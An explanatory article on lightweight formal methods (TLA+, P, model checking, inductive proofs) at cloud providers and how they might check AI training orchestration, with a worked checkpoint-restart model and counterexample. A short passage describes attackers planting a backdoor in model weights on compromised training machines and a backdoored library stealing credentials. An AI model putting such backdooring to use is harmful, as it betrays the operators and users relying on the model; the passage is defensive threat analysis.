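# Lightweight formal methods at cloud providers and their use for AI infrastructure

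## What lightweight formal methods are and which parts of an AI cluster they might check

Formal methods are mathematical techniques for checking that a computer system behaves as its designers intend. An engineer writes a specification, a precise statement of what the system may and may not do. A program then searches for behaviour that violates the specification, or checks a proof that no such behaviour exists. Formal methods have a reputation for being slow and expensive, and worth using only for products whose failure can kill, such as aircraft and medical devices.

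Lightweight formal methods are partial, mostly automated checks of a system against a precise specification, which the system's own engineers run without attempting a full proof. In *Lightweight formal methods* (1996), Jackson and Wing argued that full verification cost too much for everyday software. They wanted engineers to formalize only the details worth the expense, and to prefer an analysis that finds errors reliably over one that can certify their absence. Engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS) have used lightweight methods on the company's cloud storage and database systems since 2011, and engineers at Microsoft and Google have done similar work.

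Training a large AI model depends on schedulers, storage, access rules and networks, as a cloud service does. Lightweight formal methods might therefore give some assurance about the systems that run the training and guard the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. They give none about the model's behaviour, since a cluster could satisfy a flawless specification and still produce a model that lies to its users. In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) separate weights, whose behaviour nobody can infer by reading them, from scripts and configuration files, whose behaviour an engineer can.

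### A small specification

An invariant is a property that must hold in every state a system can reach. In a photo backup service, for example, a phone sends a photo, and the service writes it to disk and replies "saved". An obvious invariant is that every photo the service has acknowledged, and the owner has not deleted, exists in full on at least one working disk.

Invariants are a type of safety property, which limits what a system is allowed to do. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2015) gives the example that all committed data is present and correct at all times. The specification also needs a liveness property, which states what the system must eventually do, such as answer every upload. Without one, a service that never replied "saved" would satisfy the photo invariant. One bad moment in a log proves a safety violation, but no finite log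 can prove a liveness violation, because the answer might still arrive after the log ends.

Suppose the service keeps two copies of each photo, on machines A and B. To save time, it replies as soon as A has the photo and copies it to B a moment later. If A's disk fails before the copy finishes, the photo is lost. This error is in the design, and the programmers may have made no mistake. Newcombe and colleagues found that testing code is a poor way to catch such errors, because the code faithfully implements a faulty design.

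The fix is to wait for both copies before replying. Even then, the invariant holds only if at least one of the two disks survives. A specification has to include such assumptions about the environment. If the engineers had assumed that disks never fail, the faulty design would have passed.

### From random tests to proofs

*Systems Correctness Practices at Amazon Web Services* (Brooker and Desai, 2025) surveys the methods AWS uses, including both random testing and mathematical proof. These methods differ in how many of a system's possible behaviours they cover and in whether they examine the running code or a model of it.

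Property-based testing generates many random inputs and checks a stated property on each. For the photo service, a tester would generate random sequences of uploads, reads and deletions and run each on both the real code and a reference model. The model is a small program that defines the real code's correct behaviour, and here a simple table from names to photos would do. Any disagreement means a bug in the code or the model. Fuzzing also feeds a program random inputs, often steering them towards code that earlier inputs did not reach. A failing input proves that the property does not always hold, but passing is only weak evidence that it does. In *Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node*, Bornholt, Joshi and colleagues (2021) describe testing part of AWS's storage service S3 this way and say plainly that success means only that the checks could not find a bug.

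Deterministic simulation lets the tester control timing, which random inputs leave to chance. The whole distributed system runs on a single thread, and a simulator picks the order of messages, the clock readings and the failures, so an engineer can replay a rare ordering. Fault injection is a cruder method in which engineers deliberately cause failures in a test or live deployment and observe the effects. Amazon.com ran 733 such experiments before its Prime Day sale in 2024. Brooker and Desai cite a 2014 finding by Yuan and colleagues that mishandled nonfatal errors triggered 92% of the catastrophic failures in the distributed systems they examined, which is a good reason to spend effort on error-handling code.

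Model checking automatically searches the reachable states of a model, usually within set bounds, for one that breaks a property. On the photo service, it would report a four-step trace: upload, write to A, reply, A fails. An exhaustive search, once finished, has covered every ordering of events within the bounds (two machines and three photos, say). AWS engineers write such models in TLA+, Leslie Lamport's mathematical language for specifying concurrent and distributed systems, and commonly check them with a tool called TLC. They also use P, a language that models a distributed system as state machines exchanging messages.

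The bounds matter because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of machines. Ten machines with five possible conditions each have about 9.8 million combined states, and twenty have about 95 trillion. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) describes ways to skip states that are provably equivalent to others, which help a great deal on some systems and hardly at all on others. Programmers can also implement a correct design wrongly. Trace validation can catch such mistakes by checking that logs from running code show only behaviour the specification allows, but it covers only the runs that took place. AWS built a tool for this, PObserve, in 2023.

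A proof does not need the bounds. To prove an invariant *I*, one shows that *I* holds in every starting state, and that no single step from a state satisfying *I* leads to a state violating it. By induction, *I* then holds in every reachable state, however many there are. As first written, *I* often fails this test even if the system never violates it. For example, suppose the service has acknowledged a photo that only A holds. The photo invariant is true in that state, but becomes false if A fails. The repaired service can never enter that state, but the proof must still cover it until someone strengthens the invariant to say that an acknowledged photo is on both disks until one fails, and on the survivor afterwards. Finding such additions is much of the work in a proof.

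Software can do some of the proof work. An SMT solver decides whether a logical formula over strings, numbers and similar data can be made true. An engineer can use one to check whether any step breaks the invariant, and if the solver finds that none can, every step preserves it. Tools such as Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, work this way, but their proofs can be brittle. Donaldson reports that renaming identifiers can make a previously successful proof time out, and that such brittleness has delayed deployments at AWS. Proof assistants such as Isabelle and Lean take more work, because a person (or, increasingly, an AI model) writes out the argument and a program checks every step.

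Every proof has a trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for the proof's conclusion to hold for the real system. It includes the proof checker, usually the compiler and hardware, the assumptions about the environment, and the specification itself. Donaldson stresses that a proof checker cannot catch a mistake in the specification. If the specification defines "acknowledged" wrongly, the system could still lose the photos even though the proof is sound.

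The methods above are poorly suited to failures in which a brief slowdown makes clients time out and retry, the retries add load, and the system stays overloaded after the original cause has gone. Brooker and Desai call these failures metastable and rank them among the most important causes of unavailability in cloud systems. A system can fail this way without violating any invariant, and it may even answer requests eventually. AWS has used statistical simulation to study these failures.

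### Why cloud engineers settled for partial checks

Around 2013, S3 was handling 1.1 million requests a second. By 2026 it was handling more than 200 million a second and storing more than 700 trillion objects, according to AWS's *Twenty years of Amazon S3 and building what's next* (2026). An unlucky ordering of events that occurs once in a billion requests would have happened about every fifteen minutes at the older rate and happens about every five seconds at the newer one. Newcombe and colleagues observe that human intuition is bad at estimating such odds, so engineers who list what might go wrong tend to stop too early.

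The argument against full proof was the work and money it took, and the standard example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025) reports that its proof took about 12 person-years for 8,500 lines of code, an estimated $350 a line. Donaldson notes that after the seL4 team added one feature, re-verification took around a person-year. The S3 component that Bornholt and colleagues checked had over 40,000 lines and changed constantly. Their models and tests came to 20% of the size of the implementation, compared with three to ten times its size for full verification elsewhere. Amazon engineers learned TLA+ from scratch and got useful results in two to three weeks.

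These prices are falling. Donaldson says AI models became much better at writing machine-checked proofs in late 2025, so the seL4 figures are a poor guide to what a similar proof would cost today. AWS already runs automated proofs whenever engineers check in code to S3's index subsystem, to confirm that the change preserves consistency.

### Inside a training cluster

A training cluster is a set of computers, with up to tens of thousands of GPUs (the chips that do the arithmetic), working in step on one calculation. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, Institute of Foundation Models, 2026) describes a cluster in which each machine holds eight GPUs and a scheduler called Slurm decides which machines a job gets. The workers, usually one process per GPU, each handle part of the calculation and combine their results at every step over a fast internal network. In these collective operations, each worker waits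 for all the others, so a single slow or failed worker can stall them all (*Collective Communication for Distributed LLM Systems*, 2026).

The K2 Team's workers saved a checkpoint, a copy of the training state from which the run can resume, about every 250 steps. A checkpoint includes the weights and the optimizer state, which is the set of running statistics that the training algorithm uses to choose its next adjustment. Each worker wrote only its own part, or shard. A scheduled job copied finished checkpoints to S3, so the durability of the K2 models depended partly on the storage service that AWS engineers had been checking for years. When something broke, the team's own tool relaunched the run from the most recent valid checkpoint. Software that assigns machines to a training run, detects failures and restarts work is called training orchestration.

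Orchestration software in AI clusters often has to recover interrupted training jobs. In *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted incidents across 778,135 training jobs over three months. Errors from CUDA, Nvidia's GPU software, made up 36% of them (19,968 cases). Another 5,506 were hangs, in which a job stops making progress and may log nothing until a timeout 30 or 60 minutes later. Engineers also interrupted jobs 9,582 times to change code or data. Restarting a job requires finding machines, rebuilding the software environment, loading the latest checkpoint and recomputing the lost steps. Engineers can use formal methods to check whether the orchestration software responds correctly to a GPU failure no matter when it happens, although these methods can't prevent the failure itself.

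Lightweight formal methods might also check the access policies and network rules that protect the model weights. Access policies specify which people, programs and roles may read a stored checkpoint, and network rules determine which machines can reach the cluster. Engineers commonly write both as configuration, which has an exact meaning and suits a solver well. AWS has tools that prove whether access controls meet a customer's rules and whether networks are properly secured, and customers and AWS systems use them millions of times a day, according to *One-Click Formal Methods*.

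Nobody is going to verify the whole AI software stack, because it is too large. Cesarano and Monperrus measured a typical set of 48 open-source projects, spanning data collection to model serving, and found that the projects and their dependencies contain roughly 392 million lines of code. That is about 46,000 times the size of seL4, a formally verified operating system kernel. Anyone who wants assurance therefore has to choose which properties to check, and three seem worth the effort.

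### Three goals, under accident and attack

**The run resumes correctly.** After any failure, all workers restart from the same complete checkpoint, and the run eventually gets past the point where it stopped. The second requirement is a liveness property, which is easy to forget. The K2 Team had a monitor that watched the training loss (a measure of the model's prediction error) and sent the run back to an earlier checkpoint when the loss stayed too high. The team acknowledge that the monitor has no guard against resuming repeatedly from the same checkpoint. If the loss spiked again each time, the run could loop forever even though every restart was valid.

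**Stored state is intact.** Once the system marks a checkpoint complete, every shard is readable and holds what its worker wrote, even if machines crash during the writing. This is a form of crash consistency, which means that stored data is valid and complete as promised after a crash at any moment. Crash consistency does not cover numbers that were wrong before they reached the disk. Wan and colleagues describe GPUs that silently miscalculate. A single corrupted result can spread to every worker through the collective operations, and the storage system will then save the wrong values.

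**Only approved principals read the weights.** This one is a claim about every possible request, including requests that nobody has yet thought of making.

All three have to meet different demands for accidents and for attackers. A team might reasonably accept a bug that needs a once-in-a-century coincidence, but an attacker who knows of the bug will deliberately create the conditions that trigger it. Random testing loses much of its value as evidence against attackers, because it checks only a sample of behaviours and an attacker can look for one it missed. Brooker and Desai therefore reserve full proof for security boundaries such as authorization and virtualization, where a property has to hold whatever a hostile guest program tries.

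Attackers can also succeed without violating the specification. Cesarano and Monperrus recount that early in 2026, intruders published a backdoored release of LiteLLM, a library for calling language models, that stole cloud credentials from the machines that ran it. A thief with an approved principal's credentials passes every access check and can copy the weights, even though the proof that the policy admits only approved principals still holds. Checkpoint integrity can be undermined in a similar way. An intruder who controls the training machines can plant a backdoor in the weights before the workers save them, and the file's hash, a fingerprint computed from its contents, will still match. Meeting either goal therefore gives little protection against an attacker unless only the rightful holders have the credentials and the machines run the code their owners intended. Both assumptions belong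 to the trusted base.

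## Checking system designs with TLA+ and P

Engineers at Amazon and Microsoft write the critical parts of a design in TLA+ or P so that a model checker can try the rare orderings of events that reviewers overlook.

### Writing a design in TLA+

A TLA+ specification describes a system as a set of variables and the steps that may change them. In *Specification and Verification with the TLA+ Trifecta*, Konnov, Kuppe and Merz (2022) write one for the standard distributed computing problem of detecting when a group of machines has finished its work. Each machine, or node, is either active or inactive. An active node can send messages carrying new tasks, and an inactive node becomes active again when it receives one. The group has finished only when every node is inactive and no message is waiting.

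The specification has three variables. *active* records which nodes are working, *pending* counts the messages waiting for each node, and *termDetect* becomes true when the system announces that the work is over. The initial condition, which defines the allowed starting states, permits any mix of active and inactive nodes as long as no messages are waiting and the system has not announced the end before the work is over.

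Next come the actions. An action is a formula that relates the variables before a step to the variables after it, and a prime marks the "after" values. In slightly simplified notation, node *i* sends a message to node *j* like this:

```
SendMsg(i, j):   active[i]
                 pending'[j] = pending[j] + 1
                 everything else stays the same
```

The first line is the condition that only an active node may send, and the rest is the effect. Three more actions cover a node finishing its work, a node receiving a message, and the system detecting the end. A final formula joins the four actions with "or", so every step of the system is one of them. The specification doesn't fix the order of the steps, so if a message could arrive just before or just after a node finishes, the checker has to consider both orders.

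The invariant is that whenever *termDetect* is true, the work has ended. Konnov and his co-authors also state a liveness property, that once the work has ended, the system eventually detects it. For this property to hold, they must add a fairness assumption, which rules out executions where the system could report the end at any moment but never does.

### How TLC searches the states

Before the TLC model checker existed, Lamport and three colleagues tried to prove the correctness of a protocol that keeps the processors in a large computer in agreement about the contents of memory. In two person-years, they wrote a 1,900-line specification and about 6,000 lines of proof. This experience led to TLC, which Yu, Manolios and Lamport (1999) describe in *Model Checking TLA+ Specifications*. They wanted it to find mistakes in a real design and did not expect it to verify one completely.

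TLC works as follows:

1. It generates every allowed starting state, checks the invariant on each, and puts them all in a queue.
2. It takes the state at the front of the queue and computes every state that a single action could lead to.
3. If one of these is new, TLC checks the invariant on it, records which state it came from, and adds it to the back of the queue.
4. It repeats this until the queue is empty or a state breaks the invariant.

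When a state breaks the invariant, TLC follows the records back to a starting state and prints the whole path as a counterexample. Because of the queue, TLC checks all states one step from the start before any that are two steps away, so the path it prints is as short as possible. Yu and his co-authors guarantee this only when TLC runs on a single thread. Shorter paths are easier for engineers to read. TLC also reports deadlocks, which are states with no possible next step.

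To save memory, TLC stores each state it has seen as a 64-bit fingerprint. If two states had the same fingerprint, TLC would skip one of them and could miss a bug. If fingerprints behave like random numbers, the chance of any collision among a billion states is about 3%, and most collisions would not hide a bug.

Konnov and colleagues plant an error to show what a counterexample looks like. They delete the condition *active[i]* from the sending action, so that an inactive node can send. A reviewer could easily miss this omission, but TLC finds a path on which all the nodes are inactive, the system announces that the work is over, and an idle node then sends a message. This leaves a task waiting while *termDetect* is still true.

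### Why a finished search is not a proof

As written, the termination specification has infinitely many states because nodes may send any number of messages, so TLC would never finish checking it. The engineer has to choose a finite version, and Konnov and colleagues allow up to three waiting messages per node. Each node is then in one of eight conditions (active or not, with zero to three messages waiting), so *N* nodes have 8<sup>*N*</sup> combinations, plus one state in which the system has announced termination. TLC finds 4,097 states for four nodes and 262,145 for six. Because of this exponential growth, which engineers call state explosion, a faster computer can handle only a few more nodes.

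If a check finds no errors with six nodes, the design may still fail with seven, or with four messages waiting. In practice, checking small versions finds many errors. Yu and colleagues' specification of a processor's memory rules was so demanding to check that TLC could fully explore only two processors making at most one request each, but it still found an error.

Other methods can remove these bounds. Konnov and colleagues used Apalache, a checker that uses an SMT solver, to show that no single step can break their invariant. The check took 20 seconds for 100 nodes, which have too many states for TLC to list. The result covers runs of any length, but only for 100 nodes. Covering every number of nodes requires a full proof. Their invariant needed no strengthening, which is rare for a realistic protocol.

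### What Amazon's engineers found

By early 2015, seven teams at Amazon had used TLA+ on ten large systems. Newcombe and colleagues list the results for six components. Several of the specifications were written in PlusCal, a language that is closer to ordinary code and translates automatically into TLA+.

| System | Component | Specification | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| S3 | Low-level network algorithm | 804 lines, PlusCal | Two bugs, then more in proposed optimizations |
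| S3 | Background redistribution of data | 645 lines, PlusCal | One bug, then another in the first proposed fix |
| DynamoDB (database) | Replication and group membership | 939 lines, TLA+ | Three bugs, with traces of up to 35 steps |
| EBS (virtual disks) | Volume management | 102 lines, PlusCal | Three bugs |
| Lock manager | Lock-free data structure | 223 lines, PlusCal | No bugs found; missed a liveness bug |
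| Lock manager | Replication and reconfiguration | 318 lines, TLA+ | One bug; verified an aggressive optimization |

That comes to ten bugs from about 3,000 lines of specification, without counting the bugs in proposed fixes and optimizations.

Tim Rath, who designed DynamoDB's replication, had tested it heavily on a simulated network that lost, duplicated and reordered messages. He had also written informal proofs, which caught several errors in early versions. He then learned TLA+ and wrote a specification in a couple of weeks, and ran TLC on a cluster of ten machines. TLC found that the system could lose data if a particular series of failures and recoveries overlapped with other processing. The shortest path to the loss took 35 steps. Design reviews, code reviews and testing had all missed it, and Rath was convinced that more of them would have missed it too. When he later designed a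 way to move data between data centers, he added it to his existing specification, and TLC found a bug in that design as well.

At S3, Bogdan Munteanu started with an algorithm containing a known bug that had got through several reviews and surfaced only after months of testing. He took two weeks to learn TLA+ and write the specification, and TLC found the bug in seconds. His team had already designed and reviewed a fix, but when Munteanu added it to the specification, TLC found that the same failure could still happen in another way. A stronger fix passed the check. The flaw in the first fix is stronger evidence of TLA+'s value than the original bug, because the team believed that fix worked. Munteanu already knew about the original bug and could make sure his specification had enough detail to show it.

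TLC missed a bug that could cause the system to get stuck, because the lock manager's engineers never used TLC to check a liveness property.

Engineers new to TLA+ usually ask how anyone knows that the code implements the verified design, and Newcombe and colleagues answer that they do not know. They argue that a broken design almost certainly means broken code, since a coding mistake is very unlikely to cancel out a design mistake. AWS later built PObserve, its trace validation tool.

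### P, and the engineers who struggled with TLA+

The Amazon engineers in the 2015 article needed two to three weeks to learn TLA+. Ten years later, Brooker and Desai wrote that many engineers had struggled to learn it and become productive. Marc Brooker co-wrote both articles. The most likely explanation is that the early users, some of whom taught themselves on evenings and weekends, were keen, and the engineers who came after them were more typical.

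Brooker and Desai see TLA+ as difficult for most developers because it looks like mathematics and they think in code, so P was made to look like code. An engineer describes each part of the system as a state machine, a small program with a list of conditions it can be in and rules for handling incoming messages. In the photo service, the phone, machine A and machine B would each be a state machine. When A receives a photo, it might store it, send a copy to B, and move to a state called "waiting for B", in which it replies "saved" only when B's confirmation arrives. Each machine has a queue of incoming messages and sends its own without waiting for an answer. The P checker varies the order in which the machines run, much as TLC varies the order of actions, and looks for an order that breaks a stated property.

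According to P's *Case Studies*, the language began at Microsoft, where the Windows 8 team used it to write and check the drivers for USB 3.0 devices. AWS has developed it since 2019, and teams working on S3, EBS, DynamoDB, Aurora and EC2 have used it. In *Formal Modeling and Analysis of Distributed Systems*, Desai, Brooker and colleagues (2023) attribute much of P's adoption to its being a programming language. Teams can run the checker in their release process, so that a failed check blocks the release. Desai and colleagues also report that engineers found a large fraction of the bugs while writing the specification, before running any checker. If so, part of the benefit comes from having to be precise, and teams could get that part without a good checker.

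AWS continued to use TLA+ after adopting P. In *Fifteen Years of TLA+*, Brooker (2024) lists Aurora, DynamoDB, EBS and the computing service Lambda among its current uses. He also lists "reaching working engineers" as an open problem and, on how to do it, writes, "I don't know." AI may help, since P's code repository now includes an AI tool that drafts formal models from design documents.

The best-known use of P was in S3's move to strong consistency in December 2020. Until then, a program that overwrote an object in S3 and immediately read it back would, on rare occasions, get the old version. *Diving Deep on S3 Consistency* (2021), a post on All Things Distributed, the blog of Amazon's chief technology officer, Werner Vogels, explains why. S3 kept information about each object in a cache designed to keep working when parts of it failed. The problem occurred when a write went through one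 part of the cache and the following read went through another part that had not received the update.

Skipping the cache would have fixed this but made S3 slower. The engineers instead added a component called a witness, which is notified of every write. On each read, the cache checks with the witness whether its copy is out of date, and if it is, S3 fetches the current version from permanent storage. The witness keeps only a little information, in memory, so S3 can replace a failed witness quickly. The design has to work while many clients write, delete and list the same object and while witnesses fail and restart. The engineers modeled all the core protocols in P, wrote proofs of the caching algorithm, and extended the checks to running code.

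Brooker and Desai say that using P eliminated several design bugs early on, but they neither count nor describe them. According to the post, verification took more work than implementation, so this project clearly needed more than the couple of weeks typical of TLA+. For anyone who keeps checkpoints in S3, the result is that a restarting job that looks up the newest checkpoint should now get it.

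AWS engineers used models to make Aurora, Amazon's relational database, faster. When a transaction involves data on several machines, the machines must agree that it is final before the database can confirm it to the customer. In Aurora this agreement took two network round trips, each consisting of a message and a reply. While modeling the protocol in P and TLA+, the engineers found a way to reach agreement in 1.5 round trips with the same safety properties, which removes one of four successive message delays. Few database engineers would risk removing a message from a commit protocol on intuition alone, and AWS teams value these tools in large part because they can check such changes.

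### Microsoft's study of Cosmos DB

In *Understanding Inconsistency in Azure Cosmos DB with TLA+*, Hackett, Rowe and Kuppe (2022) used TLA+ to specify only what a customer of the database might see, ignoring how it works inside. Cosmos DB is a Microsoft database that keeps copies of its data in many places. Customers choose among five consistency levels. The strongest guarantees that a read returns the latest successful write, and the weakest guarantees only that the copies will eventually agree. The specification took two person-months and is 390 lines long.

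The specification's central variable is a list of all writes in order. One marker shows how far every copy has caught up, and another shows how far a majority has. Writes up to the majority marker are safe from loss. An action can delete anything beyond that marker to represent a failure that destroys recent data. TLC explored every list of up to six writes, along with random runs of up to 100 steps, and checked 14 safety and 10 liveness properties.

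The researchers found that customers could see writes out of order at a level called "consistent prefix", which Microsoft's documentation had said would never happen. Suppose there are five copies and a write succeeds once three have it. A client writes A to copies 1, 2 and 3, then writes B to copies 1, 4 and 5. If its first read goes to copy 5 and its second to copy 2, it sees B and then A. For single reads and writes, "consistent prefix" guaranteed no more than the weakest level. Microsoft has since rewritten that passage of the documentation.

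They also explained an outage in another Azure service. One server stored a task's data in Cosmos DB and told a second server to carry out the task. After a routing change, the second server sometimes could not find the data. A customer noticed after 26 days, and the problem affected thousands of subscriptions over 28 days. The failures occurred because the service used "session" consistency, under which a client is sure to see a write only if it presents the token that came with that write, and the two servers had never shared tokens. This design flaw existed before the routing change exposed it. The official review had mistakenly attributed the problem to the delay between two regions. TLC reproduced the failure in the model, and the failure disappeared when the first server passed its token to the second.

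This was an explanation after the event, by people who knew what they were looking for. The Cosmos DB team had been using TLA+ on its replication protocols for years, according to *Debugging designs with TLA+ (2018)*, but Hackett and colleagues note that the database's earlier public specifications left out data loss and the weaker kinds of read. An early draft of their own specification wrongly treated a strongly consistent write as happening all at once, and they learned of the error only when Rowe, who works on the database, explained it. TLC could not have caught this error, because it checks only the specification and not the real system. They considered comparing the specification with logs from the real system but judged Cosmos DB too large and complex for that.

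### Google's short record

Google has published little on checking its designs this way, though it may well do more than it publishes. The main publication, *Model Checking for Flexible Networking Protocols* (Johnson and Song, 2026), describes applying formal methods to protocols that Google's engineers built to route traffic across its global network, with the aim of finding bugs caused by unclear specifications. *Specifying BGP using TLA+* (Shaikh, 2024) presents a specification of the protocol that routes traffic between networks on the internet as a first step towards verifying network designs. In *ZENITH*, Namyar, Ghavidel and colleagues work towards a formally verified network controller, though all but one of them are at the University of Southern California.

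### How far to trust the success stories

Almost all of this evidence comes from engineers describing their own successes, often with a tool they had promoted or helped to build. Newcombe had campaigned for TLA+ inside Amazon, Desai is one of P's creators, and Kuppe works on the TLA+ tools. On a Microsoft Research page about industrial use, Lamport says he happened to have contacts at Intel and Amazon who were willing to describe their work. A team that spends a month on a specification and finds nothing has little reason to publish an article, and nobody knows how many teams tried TLA+ and gave up.

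None of these accounts includes a controlled comparison either, such as one between a team given a model checker and a similar team given an extra month of testing. The results also favor the model checker because it usually came last. It got credit for the bugs that reviews and tests had missed, but the table omits bugs that testing had already caught and the model checker would have missed.

Still, a counterexample is much harder to dismiss than a testimonial, because it lists steps that can be checked against the design. DynamoDB's design allowed the 35-step sequence that lost data, regardless of Rath's enthusiasm for TLA+. In another Amazon case, two engineers separately wrote specifications of the same algorithm in quite different styles, and both found the same critical bug, so the result did not depend on one person's skill. Outsiders can rerun the Cosmos DB study, whose full specification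 is public, but not the Amazon examples, because the article includes no specifications.

The evidence shows that model checking finds serious design errors that careful engineers have missed, and it would probably do the same for training orchestration. The evidence that the benefits justify the effort is much weaker. Newcombe and colleagues claim a good return on investment but publish no figures, and they warn that results may differ in other kinds of system.

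## A worked model of checkpointing and restart in a training run

Google's *What happens when one machine dies* describes the usual result of a machine failure in a large training run: communication times out, every worker exits, and the whole job restarts from the last checkpoint. This works only if the checkpoint is complete and all its shards belong together. The model below illustrates this process but does not describe any company's system. It is small enough to check by hand and contains a mistake that a careful reviewer could easily miss.

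### The protocol

Two workers, A and B, save a checkpoint at step 500. Each writes its shard to shared storage under a name that combines the step and the worker, such as `step500/A`, and then sends an acknowledgement to a coordinator. Once the coordinator has an acknowledgement from every worker, it publishes a manifest listing the checkpoint's files. A restarting run loads only checkpoints that have a manifest, so it ignores incomplete ones.

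If a machine fails before then, the run goes back to the checkpoint at step 250 and reaches step 500 again. Each launch of the job is called an attempt. Two attempts can reach step 500 with different weights, because GPUs may add the same numbers in a different order and round differently. The difference can be large when engineers restart a job to change its code or data, which they often do.

The model has five variables. *attempt* is the number of the current launch, starting at 1. *disk* records which attempt wrote each worker's file (0 if there is no file). *acks* holds the acknowledgements still in the network, *counted* holds the workers whose acknowledgements the coordinator has received during this attempt, and *published* becomes true when the manifest appears. There are four actions, and anything an action doesn't mention stays the same:

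```
Save(w):      disk[w] ≠ attempt
              disk'[w] = attempt
              acks' = acks with w added

Receive(w):   w is in acks
              acks' = acks with w removed
              counted' = counted with w added

Publish:      counted = {A, B}
              published' = true

Restart:      attempt' = attempt + 1
              counted' = {}
```

*Restart* does not change *disk* or *acks*, because files survive a restart and messages in transit can too. *Restart* can happen at any moment, including when the coordinator wrongly treats a slow machine as dead.

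The invariant is that every published manifest lists shards from one step of one attempt. File names and acknowledgements include the step, so the coordinator can't confuse different steps, and the model needs to follow only step 500. The invariant then becomes:

```
if published, then disk[A] = disk[B]
```

### How a late message breaks the invariant

| | Event | A's file | B's file | In the network | Counted |
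|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A saves its shard | attempt 1 | none | A | nobody |
| 2 | B's machine dies and the job restarts | attempt 1 | none | A | nobody |
| 3 | B saves its shard in attempt 2 | attempt 1 | attempt 2 | A, B | nobody |
| 4 | B's acknowledgement arrives | attempt 1 | attempt 2 | A | B |
| 5 | A's old acknowledgement arrives | attempt 1 | attempt 2 | nothing | A, B |
| 6 | The coordinator publishes the manifest | attempt 1 | attempt 2 | nothing | A, B |

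A has not yet saved anything in attempt 2. The coordinator counts A's old acknowledgement as a new one and publishes a manifest that mixes an old shard with a new one.

No path shorter than these six steps breaks the invariant, because any manifest requires two saves, two acknowledgements and a publication, and the shards can differ only if there is also a restart. A breadth-first search would therefore report this path or another of the same length. Real counterexamples are often only a little longer. *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to write TLA+ models of 48 open-source systems, and the counterexamples that led to the discovery of bugs had a median length of nine steps.

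Testing would probably miss this error. If A finishes its save a moment later, it overwrites the old file and the manifest becomes correct. The mixture does damage only if another failure occurs before A finishes and the next restart loads it.

### Repairing it with attempt numbers

Putting the attempt number in each acknowledgement and having the coordinator ignore any with an old number blocks the path above, but the model still has a seven-step counterexample. Suppose both workers save in attempt 1 and the coordinator correctly publishes the manifest. The run then goes back to step 250, as the K2 Team's runs could when the training loss stayed too high. When A reaches step 500 again, it overwrites `step500/A`, and the manifest from attempt 1 now lists one new file and one old one.

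Putting the attempt number in file names as well, as in `step500/attempt2/A`, prevents the overwriting. Putting it only in file names would not have been enough either, because a late acknowledgement could still make the coordinator publish a manifest listing a file that A had not yet written. The next restart would at least fail with an error, but the published checkpoint would be impossible to load.

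With both changes, the invariant holds for any number of workers and restarts. The proof is an induction over three facts:

1. If a worker has sent an acknowledgement for an attempt, its file from that attempt is in storage.
2. If the coordinator has counted a worker, that worker's file from the current attempt is in storage.
3. Every file listed in a manifest is in storage and comes from the attempt that the manifest names.

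All three facts are true at the start, when there are no acknowledgements or manifests. A worker writes its file before it sends the acknowledgement. The coordinator counts a worker only if the acknowledgement has the current number, so that worker's current file must already exist. It publishes the manifest only after counting every worker, so every file in the manifest exists. A restart empties the list of counted workers and deletes nothing else. So no action can make any of the three facts false.

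The proof also covers a worker from attempt 1 that lost contact and never received notice of the restart. The worker keeps writing files under attempt 1's names, and the coordinator ignores its messages.

The trusted base includes the assumptions that storage keeps the files it has accepted, that the cleanup job never deletes a file listed in a manifest someone may still need, and that attempt numbers never repeat. If the coordinator keeps the attempt number only in memory and its machine dies, it might start again at 1 and bring back the original bug. The coordinator should save each new number to durable storage before it launches any worker.

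The workers must also all load the same checkpoint, which the invariant does not guarantee. If each worker looked for the newest manifest separately, one might look just before a manifest appeared and another just after. *TierCheck* (2026) presents a checkpointing system for large language models in which the workers agree on the latest valid version before any of them loads it, then use version manifests and commit markers to find the right shards.

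State left over from before a crash has caused errors in real designs. In *Using TLA⁺ at Work* (2023), a former Microsoft engineer describes designing a system to let only one server at a time take a snapshot of the database behind Azure DNS. TLC found a 12-step path on which a server crashed, recovered and carried out an old instruction again. That server and another then both operated as if they were allowed to take a snapshot. The engineer had been worried about other parts of the design, but the cause was an optimization they had added. The design passed once the optimization was removed.

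### Getting the run to resume

The model also needs a liveness property: however often it restarts, the run eventually publishes a checkpoint for step 500.

The model as written doesn't satisfy this property, because nothing forces any action to happen. The usual remedy is to add a fairness assumption, as in the termination specification. Fairness for *Save*, *Receive* and *Publish* means assuming that every live worker finishes writing, the network delivers every acknowledgement, and the coordinator doesn't hang. If the network can lose messages, workers have to resend them.

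Even this is too weak, since a machine could die just before the last acknowledgement on every attempt. The run would then restart forever without breaking any fairness rule. Engineers must therefore assume that failures eventually pause long enough for the run to complete a checkpoint. *KUBEDIRECT* (2026), which uses TLA+ to check a faster way of starting programs on a cluster, explicitly makes a similar assumption that the components are all connected infinitely often, and long enough each time to pass a message from one end to the other.

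An engineer can easily make this assumption by accident. The number of attempts has no limit, so TLC can finish only if the engineer caps it, for example at three. Once the third attempt starts, the model allows no more failures, and the liveness property passes. An engineer who forgot about the cap might conclude that the run always recovers, but the check covered only runs that fail at most twice.

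Liveness also gets much less attention than safety. Under 1% of the properties that Cheng and colleagues' agents wrote concerned liveness, though the agents also used TLC to check for deadlocks.

### Google's ads training controller

*Scalable Machine Learning Training Infrastructure for Online Ads Recommendation and Auction Scoring* (Kurian, Sardashti and colleagues, 2025) describes a stricter protocol that Google uses in production, in a service that trains thousands of models a year to recommend and score ads. A program called the Controller divides training into epochs, which might last an hour each, and hands out the data for each one.

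At the end of an epoch, the Controller makes every component finish its outstanding work and stop, and only then writes a checkpoint. If any component fails, the Controller doesn't write one, and the next epoch starts from the previous checkpoint and trains again on the failed epoch's data. The machines may process some data twice, but the restart discards what the model learned the first time, so the model learns from every piece of data exactly once.

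To add this guarantee, the small model would need one more variable, for the position in the data, and one more invariant: the weights in a checkpoint reflect all the data before its recorded position and none after it. Draining the pipeline makes this invariant easy to satisfy because no worker is halfway through a batch when the Controller saves, but it also stalls training at every checkpoint.

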